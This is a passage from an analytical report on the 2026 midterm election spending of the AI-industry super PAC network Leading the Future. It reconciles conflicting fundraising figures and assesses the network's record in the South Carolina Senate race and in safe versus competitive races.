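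The published fundraising totals are hard to compare. Curi gives more than $140 million, in line with the group's own announcements. Citation Needed gives $80.8 million for the super PACs alone, which seems about $5 million too high because the donors listed on its page account for only about $75.9 million. It probably counts one $5 million transfer twice, since it lists $5.5 million as raised by Think Big, and nearly all of Think Big's money came from the lead committee.

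If the network raised $75.9 million, spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures and had about $20 million left, roughly $18 million went elsewhere. It may have funded staff, consultants, fundraising or grants to affiliates, which a tally of independent expenditures would not include.

The October cash figures also disagree. Hashim and Irwin wrote that the super PACs had "over $20m", while The Intercept reported $34 million across the network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network disclosed about $9 million in further spending between mid-October and December. Subtracting that from $34 million leaves about $25 million, which is close to WIRED's final figure once other costs are included. If the network had started with just over $20 million, it would have needed new donations to reach that figure. Citation Needed's page shows no cash remaining,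 probably because data is missing.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. It supported the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

On 4 November, White put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, and Stan put it at $4.8 million the next day. Citation Needed, White's project, had raised its figure to $5.2 million by December. Super PACs report spending in stages, so late filings probably explain most of the increase. The figures cover Graham's primary runoff, which she won, and the general election.

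Part of it came from Building the Future, a new super PAC that Leading the Future's network had set up to support candidates in favour of data centres. It began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million in all. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. Think Big's advertising for Hoyle had avoided AI altogether, but Building the Future was formed around one of the AI industry's least popular causes.

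Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests that she thought data centres were a good subject for attack, but it is much harder to say that they decided the race. Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Ohio, Iowa, Texas and Kansas, and most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry's spending fight lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Graham might well have lost even without help from AI investors.

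### Safe seats and competitive races

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that backing likely winners made Fairshake's record look better than it was. The crypto network advertised wins in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Leading the Future also spent much of its money on favourites, including Hoyle, Torres and Menendez. Fox noted in May that Think Big was entering races that were not close, citing Hoyle and Representative Jimmy Panetta of California as examples. This pattern grew stronger in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly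 in safe seats.

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres. This may be why the network held back in close races. But it had been helping safe incumbents since at least May, before most of the backlash, so the autumn pattern need not mean it had become more cautious.

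Its record in contested races is mixed. Four of its largest commitments went to races in which the outcome was in real doubt:

| Race | Network spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate, runoff and general election | $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Won the runoff, lost in November |
| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Lost |
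| Illinois 8th District, Democratic primary | $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Won |

On these figures from Citation Needed, $9.3 million went to the winning side and $6.6 million to the losing side. The crypto and AI super PACs combined did worse. White found that they had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending in Ohio, and Leading the Future was clearly a major spender in only one of the nine losses, South Carolina.

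The New York result, however, makes the group look more successful than it was. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won the seat in November. Hashim and Irwin noted that Lasher had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies by mid-October. Leading the Future spent more on that race than on any other and helped to elect someone who also wants strict rules. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

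Leading the Future has judged itself by a different standard. After Bores's defeat, Josh Vlasto spoke to Axios only about supporting candidates who favour a national framework. By that measure, an easy win for Hoyle or Torres counts as much as a close one, provided they later vote for the framework the group wants. The group did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment in late October. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But Public First was describing a rival's defeat, and Republicans it had supported also lost that night.
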